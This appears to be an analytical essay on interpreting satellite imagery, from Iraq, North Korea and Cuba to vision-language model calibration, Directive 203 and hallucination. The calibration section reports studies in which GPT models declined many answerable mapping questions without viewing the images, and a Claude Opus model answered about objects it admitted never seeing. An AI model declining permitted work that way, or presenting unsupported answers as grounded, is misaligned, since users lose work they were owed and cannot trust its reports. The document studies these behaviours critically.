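On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented some of these images to the United Nations. He warned that such photographs are hard for the average person to interpret, and "hard for me", so he would explain how specialists interpreted them (Powell, 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, White House transcript). Most of his audience had to rely on his explanation.

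Powell showed an image of 15 bunkers at Taji and identified four as active chemical weapons bunkers. His "sure signs" were a special security building and a decontamination truck. He then showed an image of two of the bunkers taken on 22 December, as UN inspectors were arriving. The truck and some tents had gone and the inspectors found nothing, which led Powell to suspect that someone had tipped Iraq off. He treated the truck as evidence of chemical weapons when it was there and of concealment when it was gone. He had also told the council that the truck moved among the four bunkers, and a fire truck on its rounds could have produced much the same pair of images.

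The Senate committee compared Powell's claims about al-Musayyib with the intelligence behind them. Powell said that Iraq had used the site to ship chemical weapons for at least three years. Speechwriters had based this on a CIA line about "movement activity" since 1999, but the reports showed possible chemical shipments only in the spring of 2002. Powell also told the council that a human source had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons there when the photograph was taken in May, although the source's report covered August to November. He said that Iraq had removed "the crust of the earth" to hide chemical evidence, but the imagery report described such grading as a common fire precaution at ammunition depots that could also hide evidence.

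Elsewhere in the speech, Powell did compare activity with a baseline. He said that a convoy had appeared at a biological facility two days before inspections resumed, and that analysts almost never saw one there although they monitored the site regularly. The facility appears to be the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute. The Senate committee found that the imagery agency's analysts disagreed about what the activity at Amiriyah that November meant, and that the agency should have told Powell about the disagreement.

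In a letter two weeks later, Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Aldouri (2003), called the presentation a set of fabrications and complained that Iraq had received seven minutes to answer a 90-minute speech. Iraq might have sent such a letter whether or not the accusations were true, so it could not settle what the trucks were carrying.

### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea promised to freeze its production of plutonium in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Well before then, American satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ri, in the north-west. Suspicion grew when it emerged that the military construction crew there had also built Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the volume of excavated soil led some people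 to think the site could hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. They thought the site's dams and pipeline would supply a reactor's cooling water.

The suspicion became public in August 1998. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998) summarised a New York Times report that intelligence agencies believed they had found the centrepiece of an effort to revive the weapons programme. A wire story in the Los Angeles Times, *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*, said that the plant would take two to six years to complete, but that national security officials had reached no conclusion. A week later, Defense Secretary William Cohen said he had no information showing a violation, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998). Sources also disagree on the location. News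 reports put the site 25 miles north-east of Yongbyon, while the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni* puts it about 50 miles to the north-west.

By October a South Korean opposition lawmaker was predicting that North Korea would soon make enough plutonium there for eight to ten weapons a year. FAS gives the excavated volume as 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. That is roughly the earth dug out for 360 Minuteman silos, so analysts were right that something very large was under way. But a spoil heap shows only how much rock has come out, not whether the space underground is one tall hall, which a reactor would need, or several kilometres of narrow tunnel.

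Kenneth Quinones, a former head of the State Department's North Korea desk, had seen on his visits how heavily the country relied on underground facilities of many kinds. In his Nautilus Institute essay *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he urged Washington to inspect the site before deciding what it was. Congress was meanwhile threatening to cut off money for the Agreed Framework.

North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit, then settled for less. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* describes an American project to help grow potatoes, alongside food aid that Washington insisted was purely humanitarian. In May 1999, a team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site and measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed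 equipment, according to the State Department report reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The technical conclusions listed by FAS were that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and that its size and layout made it unsuitable for a plutonium reactor. The State Department (2000) announced that a second team had found the tunnels unchanged and still empty a year later.

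Sceptics pointed out that satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the first visit, and suspected that North Korea had moved equipment out. Powell later made the same argument about Iraqi sites, but inspectors had better evidence against it at Kumchang-ri. Even if North Korea could have trucked machinery away in a few weeks, it could hardly have turned a finished reactor hall back into bare tunnel.

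The inspectors disproved the belief that North Korea was building a reactor or a reprocessing plant at the site in 1999, which had put the Agreed Framework at risk. They did not establish what the tunnels were for. American experts thought North Korea could adapt them to nuclear use with substantial changes. NTI relays a defector's claim that the tunnels vented fumes from an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometres away. That claim reached the public through a Chinese debriefing and a Korean translation, and NTI lists the site's status as "unknown".

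### Missiles found and warheads missed in Cuba

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed new military installations in Cuba. By the next day, analysts had found evidence of Soviet nuclear missiles in the pictures, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. Their inference was sound and fairly simple, because a ballistic missile more than 20 metres long has few peaceful uses.

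The missiles' nuclear warheads were harder to find. The Soviet forces kept many of them in a central depot at Bejucal, which American aircraft photographed repeatedly in the most dangerous week of the crisis. The National Security Archive recounts that analysts paid the depot little attention because they saw no strong security there. It had a single fence, and they evidently assumed that a government would guard nuclear warheads heavily. Low-level photographs from 23, 25 and 26 October also clearly showed vans of the kind that carried the warheads, but the analysts did not know what the vans were for. The journalist Michael Dobbs made the identification decades later by combining the original photographs with interviews with Soviet officers who had handled the warheads, in research published by the National Security Archive (2008).

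American officials also did not know how many nuclear weapons, or what kinds, had reached the island. Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, put the total at 158, while the Nuclear Museum gives 162, a figure Russian officials disclosed after the Cold War. Nearly 100 of them were short-range tactical weapons, including cruise missiles that Soviet troops would most likely have used against the invasion the United States was preparing. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, lists these weapons among the intelligence misses of the crisis, along with nuclear torpedoes and Soviet troops. The Nuclear Museum counts almost 42,000 Soviet soldiers, most of whom had arrived in civilian clothes.

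The same ignorance affected the check on the Soviet withdrawal. Fidel Castro refused to admit UN inspectors, so the Americans watched from the air and sea as ships took the missiles away. Satisfied, they lifted the naval blockade on 20 November, while the tactical weapons were still on the island, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. The Soviet navy loaded those weapons only on 30 November and sailed with them the next day, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012). Analysts had correctly reported the departure of every missile they were counting, but they had no list of the other weapons and no inspectors on the ground who might have found them.

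### Which causes a VLM would share

A VLM learns associations much as the Iraq analysts did, from examples that paired an object with an interpretation. If most of the tankers in its training data had captions about chemical weapons, it will tend to mention chemical weapons when it describes a new one. Rare military vehicles are especially likely to cause this error because public pictures of them come largely from news stories and government briefings about suspicious sites, and few people publish captioned satellite images of water trucks at ordinary depots. Powell's slides have been online since 2003, and a model may have learned from them without learning that the claims were false. Conversely, a model trained on heavily fenced warhead stores could pass over a lightly fenced one, as the analysts did at Bejucal.

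The wording of a question can also introduce an inference into the answer. "Which of these is the decontamination vehicle?" presupposes that there is one, whereas "What vehicles are in this image?" does not. With a VLM, that presupposition makes some answers more probable independently of the image. A good human analyst might object to the question, and a model may too, but its users cannot count on it.

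Background text can also influence how an image is interpreted. Analysts who studied the trucks at al-Musayyib knew that officials there had stalled UN inspectors in 1997. A VLM that receives the words "suspected chemical weapons depot" along with an image is in a similar position, and it may go from identifying a tanker to inferring a stockpile within a single paragraph. The WMD Commission could separate the layers of the Iraq judgement afterwards because different people had written them down at different times, but reviewers may find this harder when a model produces all the layers together.

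Users can test for this influence more easily in a VLM than in a human analyst, who would remember earlier answers. They can submit the same image in several separate sessions, describing the site as a chemical weapons store, a conventional ammunition depot or a fire station, or giving no description. If the label "decontamination vehicle" appears only with the first description, the description produced the label. Users can also ask the VLM for a bare list of objects first and for innocent explanations afterwards. This takes seconds, but users still have to take the explanations seriously.

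Some of the background is real evidence, so withholding all of it would be a mistake. The builders of Yongbyon really were digging at Kumchang-ri, and nobody could have worked out what the vans at Bejucal were for from their shape alone. It seems better to get one reading without the background and another with it, and to require someone to explain any difference.

Machine reading would reduce fatigue, but neither inquiry into Iraq blamed fatigue, and it does not explain the misreading of Kumchang-ri. Powell described specialists bent over light tables for hours, whereas software applies the same settings to every image. Software might have helped at Bejucal, where analysts had many photographs and very little time. It could have searched every picture of Cuba for the same van, but only if somebody had already known that the van mattered.

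The larger benefit might come from examining sites more evenly. Analysts concentrate on suspect sites, so they rarely learn how often a suspicious-looking object appears at innocent ones. In 2002, a program could have provided that comparison by counting Samarra-type tankers at every Iraqi depot in the image archive, and an object detector would have been enough. The program could also have logged every image it processed, including those without tankers, and reported tankers per image instead of a raw total.

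Software that reads images does not decide where the satellites point, though. When NGA's ASPEN programme sets its baselines of normal activity, it will have to allow for changes in how often satellites photograph each site. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistake of March 2002 at thousands of sites at once.

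## Stating how sure an analyst is, and whether a model can do the same

People who act on an intelligence report need to know how likely it is to be wrong. American analysts have been trying to agree on words for this since the 1950s, largely because of Sherman Kent, a CIA official. Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* opens with an officer reporting from aerial photographs that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is almost certainly military, and that its owners will possibly, or even probably, develop it into a strategic base. Kent regards the runway as close to fact, because the camera recorded it. The military purpose is a judgement from circumstantial evidence, such as the aircraft parked there, and he puts its likelihood at about 90 percent. The future base is little more than a guess, since the owners may not have decided yet.

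Kent had learned in 1951 how poorly words can convey odds. That March, the Board of National Estimates, on which he sat, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind, Kent said about 65 percent. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

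Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale with five grades between certainty and impossibility: almost certain (93 ± 6 percent), probable (75 ± 12 percent), chances about even (50 ± 10 percent), probably not (30 ± 10 percent) and almost certainly not (7 ± 5 percent). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility". Colleagues whom Kent nicknamed the "poets" objected that the scale gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would still miss the intended meaning. Kent conceded the point about readers. He never got the scale printed in the agencies' estimates.

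### Directive 203

Congress took up the problem in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate on Iraq. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a revision of that directive, contains the current likelihood scale. ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards* lists only one later revision, in June 2023.

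The directive sets nine "analytic tradecraft standards". An analytic product should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements;
3. separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgements;
4. assess plausible alternative explanations;
5. be relevant to its readers;
6. argue clearly and logically, and acknowledge contrary evidence;
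7. explain how its judgements differ from earlier ones;
8. make the most accurate judgements possible, including difficult ones;
9. use visual material where it helps.

For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, and ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
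| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands are wide enough that a treaty violation analysts call "unlikely" could have a 45 percent chance of being real. Still, the answers Kent collected in 1951 would span three whole bands, so the scale rules out the worst misunderstandings if people use it. A practitioner's critique in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome, and suggests that some analysts choose "likely" or "unlikely" without consulting it.

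### Likely, with low confidence

Directive 203 separates the likelihood of an event from analytic confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood.

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether a closed hangar holds a bomber tonight, when cloud has hidden the base. She has clear images from every previous evening of the past year, and on seven evenings in ten they show a bomber being towed inside. She can write, "The hangar likely holds a bomber. We have high confidence in this judgement, because it rests on a year of clear images." Now suppose she has only one blurred image of tyre tracks and a tip from an untested source. She might still estimate a 70 percent chance and write the same first sentence, but her second would be, "We have low confidence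 in this judgement, because it rests on one poor image and one untested source." If the source turned out to be lying, this estimate might fall to 30 percent, whereas one discredited tip would hardly change an estimate based on a year of images.

The two scales are not fully independent, though. A National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, then reports low confidence. The paper calls this pairing nonsensical because the evidence that determines confidence also determines the likelihood. An analyst with weak evidence has no good reason to put the likelihood at 95 percent, unless the event is very common anyway.

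The same paper, based on information up to April 2019, finds that agencies disagreed about what high, moderate and low confidence meant, that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and that senior readers were confused. It considers replacing the levels. The directive still doesn't define them, so a developer who wants a VLM to follow the American rules has target percentages for likelihood but nothing comparable for confidence.

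### Three numbers from a VLM

The most direct measure of a VLM's confidence is the probability it calculates for each token it writes. If the question is "Is there a bomber on the apron? Answer yes or no" and "yes" gets a probability of 0.93, a user can treat 0.93 as the model's confidence. Token probabilities are harder to interpret in longer answers, because "bomber", "large aircraft" and "Tu-95" might all be correct and the probability is split among them. Companies that sell access to a model may also withhold its token probabilities.

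Users can instead ask the model how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the reply may not match the probabilities behind the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models tend to round such figures to the nearest 5 percent, as people do, and that overconfidence grew as the questions got harder.

A third method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. If it identifies a bomber in eight runs out of ten, the agreement is 80 percent. Ten runs take ten times as much computing as one, and comparing them doesn't reveal an error that recurs every time, such as one caused by shrinking the image until the bomber and a tanker aircraft look alike.

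All three methods estimate likelihood, the chance that an answer is right. A figure of 70 percent would look the same for the hangar with a year of images and the hangar with the tyre tracks. The user can also ask for an account of the evidence, but then has to judge whether that account is accurate.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. If an analyst calls 100 things 70 percent likely and about 70 of them turn out to be so, she is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary for models is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

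ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are correct, and conf_b their average confidence. Suppose a model reads 100 images of air bases and gives these confidences:

| Confidence | Readings | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
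| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.09, or 9 percentage points. The model was right 72 times, while its average confidence was 81 percent. The gap between confidence and accuracy is largest for the answers a commander would be most inclined to act on.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence figures are useless for telling good readings from bad ones. If the same model had attached 72 percent to every answer, for example, its ECE would have been zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point. Testers therefore often add a second measure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss,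 and 1 is perfect. The model in the table scores 0.62.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about everyday photographs. The model's token probabilities averaged 0.999, but only 55.6 percent of its answers were correct, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.443. Every answer fell in the highest confidence bin, so a rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a human would have sent none.

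### Tests on overhead images and elsewhere

In *EarthRecord*, the most relevant recent test, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 12 multimodal models up to four decades of raw satellite data on 56 places and asked how the land had changed, for example whether a lake had shrunk or a forest had burned. The models wrote their own programs to process the data, attempted every question three times, and gave a confidence level with each answer. The table compares average confidence with accuracy for five of the models, excluding runs in which a model declined to answer. "Calculation" questions only require applying a formula to the data, while "mapping" questions require identifying what is on the ground from the images.

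| Model | Calculation: confidence | Calculation: correct | Mapping: confidence | Mapping: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 94.2% | 63% | 78.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 93.9% | 77% | 80.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 94.9% | 82% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 91.8% | 91% | 66.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89% | 82.5% | 82% | 55.0% |

The three models at the top were underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident. Opus 5.5 claimed at least 90 percent confidence in 1.9 percent of its runs and was right in all of those. Gemini 3 Flash claimed it in 89 percent of its runs and was right in 85 percent of those. A claim of 90 percent therefore means something different for each model, and an agency that switched models would have to learn how to interpret the new model's confidence. On the mapping questions, which are closer to an imagery analyst's work, accuracy fell further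 than confidence for nearly every model.

The models' confidence partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.85 across the 12 models. Repeating a question would also have exposed some mistakes. Of the wrong answers from the six leading models, 35 percent were to questions that the same model got right on another attempt. The other 65 percent were to questions that the model never got right, so agreement between attempts could have been falsely reassuring. These results concern forests, water and towns, mostly at resolutions too coarse to show a vehicle, and may not apply to weapons sites.

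Poor image quality can also make a model's confidence less reliable. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 vision encoders, like those inside VLMs, by attaching simple classifiers to them. On four sets of clean satellite and aerial images, average accuracy was 84 percent and most encoders had an ECE of only a few points. With simulated cloud of medium severity, accuracy fell to 34 percent, and the ECE exceeded 20 points for every encoder but one. Nearly all became overconfident, and the problem was worse for encoders trained on overhead images than for those trained on ordinary photographs. Standard corrections fitted to clean images did not fix the miscalibration. Lehmann and colleagues also reviewed 152 papers introducing models for overhead images and found none that reported calibration.

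Other tests of VLMs used everyday photographs or exam questions. In most of them, stated confidence was poorly calibrated, particularly for older and smaller models. In *VMMU* (2025), a test built from Vietnamese questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence averaged 97 percent, with an ECE of 48 points. The reasoning model o3 was the most accurate, with an average stated confidence of 57 percent and an ECE of 18 points. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) also found persistent miscalibration, though less of it in models that reason over images. Together with the results for Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, these findings suggest that overconfidence is a fault of particular models and that developers can reduce it.

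Token probabilities are often a better guide to whether an answer is right than the confidence a model states. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on food photographs with blur, glare, compression and other faults. The stated confidence of one, Qwen2-VL-2B, averaged 87 to 90 percent in every condition, whether or not its answers were right. Its token probabilities usually separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC above 0.9. In very dark images, however, its accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, about what guessing would achieve, while its stated confidence and token probabilities each moved by no more than six points. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs. For satellite images, that would mean measuring cloud, haze and blur first, and refusing a reading when they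 exceed some limit.

There is also some evidence that agreement between a model's answers can indicate how confident it should be. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), researchers gave language models the same table in several formats and counted matching answers. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 45 to 63 percent compared with the models' stated confidence. The study did not test images, but a similar method for satellite images might vary the crop, contrast or sensor.

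### Whether a model's reading can meet the directive

One could argue that a VLM's reading cannot satisfy Directive 203 however well calibrated it is, because besides a probability, the directive requires an account of the sources, reasoning that supports the judgement, and an assessment of alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments are relevant to whether a model can account for its sources. In 22 cases they altered the data from one satellite, usually by scaling its values by up to 20 percent, and left the other satellites' data alone. Nothing had changed on the ground, and a model could have found the fault by comparing satellites. Even so, 53.5 percent of the previously correct answers became wrong. The models attributed the apparent change to the instrument in only 3.5 percent of the failed runs. In one run, GPT-6 Sol reported that a second satellite showed no significant decline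 in a forest's greenness, but still answered that the greenness had declined. Its answer acknowledged the contrary evidence, as the directive requires, but gave it no weight.

In the small VLMs that Yang, Han and colleagues studied in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), a reader also could not use the written reasoning to judge whether the stated confidence was deserved. These models describe an image, reason about it, answer, and then state a confidence. The researchers replaced the description with a different one and measured how far the confidence shifted. In the original model, it barely changed in about 40 percent of comparisons. In a version that other researchers had trained for better calibration, using the method described in *VL-Calibration* (2026), it barely changed in 82 to 90 percent. When Yang and colleagues hid all the reasoning, confidence rose. A larger model trained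 with the *VL-Calibration* method had an ECE of only 0.081, so it looked well calibrated. The images were mostly of mathematics problems, and the models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

The complaint about alternatives is weaker because a VLM will list them on request, but it is hard to tell whether the list affects the conclusion.

Defenders of these models can reply that human analysts fall short as well. Kent's colleagues could not agree on what their own sentence meant, and the 2002 estimate on Iraq was wrong about chemical weapons despite its "high confidence". But the disagreement among Kent's colleagues is evidence of poor communication and does not show that their probabilities were wrong. Testing analysts' probabilities would require a long record of numerical judgements and their outcomes, and analysts who write "likely" without consulting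 the scale leave no such record.

A model can build up a track record quickly. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their 12 models 1,518 times, including the control experiments. An agency could test a VLM on thousands of archived images whose contents it has since confirmed, and repeat the test after every update. A human analyst could not take that test every month, and repeating it would be less informative because she would remember the answers. If the judgments a model rated 80 percent likely had proved right 80 percent of the time on similar images, a reader would have better grounds for trusting that figure than for trusting most human uses of "likely".

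However, a model's record is a good guide only to cases that resemble those in the record. Lehmann and colleagues' clean-image results would have been a poor guide to accuracy on cloudy days. Confirmed examples are also scarce for treaty questions. An agency might collect 1,000 confirmed images of parked bombers, but it is unlikely to collect that many of treaty violations. If a model has correctly read 18 of 20 open silos, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 70 to 97 percent. With 900 correct out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88 and 92 percent.

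Frequent measurement can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Seeking in Space* (2026) sent models through indoor scenes to look for objects and then questioned them. In 37 percent of its episodes, a Claude Opus model noted that it had never seen an object but answered anyway. This was sensible because the scoring rule gave no credit for declining an answerable question. In Zhang and colleagues' test, three GPT models often declined to answer. On questions that required mapping what was on the ground, they reported insufficient evidence in 46 to 67 percent of runs, mostly without viewing an image, although they were usually right when they did answer. The directive's eighth standard tells analysts not to avoid a difficult judgement merely because they might be wrong. A model that declines half the hard questions would breach that standard, even though it would appear cautious.

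On balance, a tested model can state likelihood at least as meaningfully as an analyst can, under the conditions in which it was tested. Its track record is much less useful for stating analytic confidence, because results from thousands of images do not describe the evidence in the disputed one. People or ordinary software can provide part of that description by recording the image's date, resolution, cloud cover and viewing angle, and whether data from another sensor support the finding. An analyst still has to decide how much those facts should lower confidence.

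### NGA's label, and what kind of thing a model is

In June 2025, NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced that the agency had begun labelling products that no person had touched as "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Freedberg's (2025) report of his remarks, the label includes a matrix, filled in automatically by software, that shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions. He also argued that a human might need to check the model's work in targeting, warning and navigation.

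The label is a sensible start, since readers cannot allow for machine error unless they know a machine was involved. The details NGA has made public cover the machine's role but not how often it is wrong. The agency declined to release the full text, so the label may contain more. A more useful version would give the model's accuracy on similar images, the number of images tested, and whether the current image falls outside the tested conditions.

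How much more a reader needs to know depends on whether the model is a tool, a source or an analyst. If it is a tool, like software that sharpens an image, the analyst who uses it is responsible for the result and needs to know the tool's error rate. An object detector that marks aircraft fits this role because the analyst can check each mark by eye. A VLM that writes a paragraph about a site's purpose fits it less well, because the paragraph contains inferences that the analyst did not make and may not notice.

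Treating the model as a source would invoke the directive's first standard, which covers a source's accuracy, possible bias and exposure to deception. ODNI took a step in this direction in December 2024 when, according to Federal News Network, it signed a standard on citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI. A summary by Pangea Research describes this as the first time the rules covered citations for computer vision and generative AI. It is less clear how they apply when a government uses its own model to interpret a secret image.

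Counting a model as a source risks double counting. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he looks for several overlapping sources before accepting a high-confidence identification. Suppose the odds that a launcher is under a shelter are even, and two independent sources each multiply those odds by four. The odds become 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If the second source is a VLM reading the same photograph as the analyst, it may add almost nothing, and the odds are closer to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Three runs of one model shouldn't count as three sources either, and two models trained on much the same images are likely to share some mistakes.

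A model is a poor fit for the role of analyst. Directive 203 expects analysts to train every year, to be aware of their own assumptions, and to take complaints about politicised analysis to an ombuds, which makes little sense for software. The directive also makes the head of each agency responsible for seeing that its analytic products meet the standards. If NGA issued a fully automatic report that a state had broken a treaty, its director would have to answer for a judgement that nobody at the agency had made.

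## Hallucination: when a model reports what the image does not show

A VLM can report a truck where the image shows only bare ground, and add its colour and the direction it is facing. The analysts who misjudged Iraq's ammunition depots, by contrast, were looking at real trucks. A false description reads like an accurate one, so an analyst who does not check it against the image is unlikely to notice the error.

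### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is model output that the image contradicts or does not support. Suppose an image of an ammunition depot shows one tanker truck and a closed bunker. A model that reports two tankers has hallucinated one. If it reports missiles inside the bunker, that is also a hallucination, even if missiles are there, because nothing in the image supports the claim.

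If the model's report says that the object under the tarpaulin could be a vehicle or a stack of crates, the ambiguity is real and the analyst needs a better picture. "A missile launcher under a tarpaulin" would be a hallucination, because the image cannot support that much certainty. Leaving out the tanker is an omission, which an analyst will find only by searching the whole image again. A report that correctly identifies the tanker but infers that the bunker holds chemical weapons repeats the Iraq analysts' mistake.

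Researchers define hallucination differently, so readers cannot directly compare hallucination rates across studies. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) counted invalid reasoning as a "logical" hallucination. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), by much of the same team, also counted omissions, such as failing to mention cars entering a car park.

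*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts hallucinations about overhead images into five types. Its examples are mostly civilian, so the military ones below are hypothetical.

| Type | What the model gets wrong | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Image attributes | The kind of sensor, or the resolution | Treats a radar image as a photograph and reports a black runway as fresh asphalt |
| Image scene | The kind of place | Calls a fertiliser plant a missile base |
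| Object existence | Whether an object is there | Reports a launcher on an empty pad |
| Object attributes | An object's colour, shape or position | Reports a closed silo door as open |
| Object relations | How objects compare, or where they are relative to one another | Places a truck inside the security fence when it is outside |

A mistake about the whole image can lead to mistakes about the objects in it. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model mistook a greyscale image for a colour one and then described farmland as ten buildings. In another, a model described a railway station as a large industrial building with "numerous windows along its sides", though an overhead image could hardly show them.

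### Why models hallucinate

Some of the evidence in an image is lost before it reaches the language model. A mobile missile launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide measures about 67 pixels by 10 in an image with 30-centimetre pixels. If software shrinks the image to a tenth of its width and height, the launcher measures about 7 pixels by 1. The vision encoder then cuts the image into patches, and a patch of 14 by 14 pixels covers 42 metres by 42 metres of ground. The launcher takes up about 3 percent of that area, so the numbers the encoder produces for the patch mostly represent the surrounding grass or concrete.

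Models can also fail when the detail survives. A VLM computes attention weights, which set how much each image token contributes to the next word. The March study by Liu and colleagues describes "cannot find" failures, in which the weights spread over a large scene and miss the small area the question concerns. In "cannot see clearly" failures, the weights settle on the right area, but the target is too small or blurred to identify. Either way, the model still writes an answer, with little information from the image to guide it.

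Language habits can then determine the answer. *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 9,275 overhead images, then gave some of them the same questions without the images. Most of the models built for overhead images did almost as well without the images, while some general-purpose models did clearly worse. This may be partly because many of the specialised models were already scoring not far above guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. Fu and colleagues suggest that repeated training on similar questions teaches a model to rely on the wording and the answer options.

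Once a model has described an object that is not in the image, it bases later text on that description. In the March study, invalid reasoning often accompanied a false claim about an object or its attributes.

Another cause is a bias towards "yes". Most questions in training sets ask about things that are in the picture, so "yes" is usually the right answer. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can work out how probable each answer is at each layer. Zhou and colleagues did this for one case in which a model wrongly answered "yes". "No" had a high probability at several layers, including some near the end, but "yes" overtook it at the last one. The model had apparently extracted enough from the image to answer correctly, though a single example cannot show how often this happens.

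A question that assumes an object is present, such as "What colour is the launcher?", makes the bias worse, because a model trained on few questions with false premises will tend to name a colour anyway. People who don't know much about overhead images are likely to ask such questions by accident.

Unfamiliar sensors and poor conditions cause further errors. Zhou and colleagues found that mPLUG-Owl3, a general-purpose model, avoided hallucination on 87 percent of questions about whether an object existed, but on only 17 percent of questions about the image itself, such as whether it was in colour. Fu and colleagues showed models an optical image and asked which of several radar images, if any, covered the same place. GPT-4o got 73 percent right, while most of the specialised models scored between 20 and 30 percent.

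*RemoteShield* (Min, Yao and colleagues, 2026) added simulated cloud and fog to images and reworded the questions as hurried or rambling users might put them. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about the images fell from 71 to 58 percent. GeoChat, a model built for overhead images, fell from 81 to 49 percent. These figures cover wrong answers of every kind, so they do not measure how much of the loss was hallucination.

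Models may also overlook rare equipment such as missile launchers, or mistake it for something more common, because public images show far more airliners than launchers. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) had models describe 203 images of military sites, most or all of them surface-to-air missile sites. GeoChat and another specialised model, RS-LLaVA, never used the words "military", "missile" or "silo". When describing weapons sites, models may leave out what is there at least as often as they invent things.

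### Measured rates

Zhou and colleagues' RSHallu test contains 2,023 question-and-answer pairs about images of places such as airports, harbours and storage tanks. Three experts wrote 1,080 of the pairs and included questions with false premises and questions whose right answer is "no". Experts graded 300 answers from each of seven models, giving half a mark when the image was too coarse to show whether the answer was right.

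The share of hallucination-free answers ranged from 36 percent for LHRS-Bot to 69 percent for mPLUG-Owl3. The models were most consistently weak on object attributes, where none scored above 57 percent. Special training on overhead images did not reliably help, since LHRS-Bot and GeoChat scored below all three general-purpose models. All seven are small models that newer ones have long since overtaken. The scores are also close to ordinary accuracy, because a wrong answer to a short question about an image usually contradicts the image.

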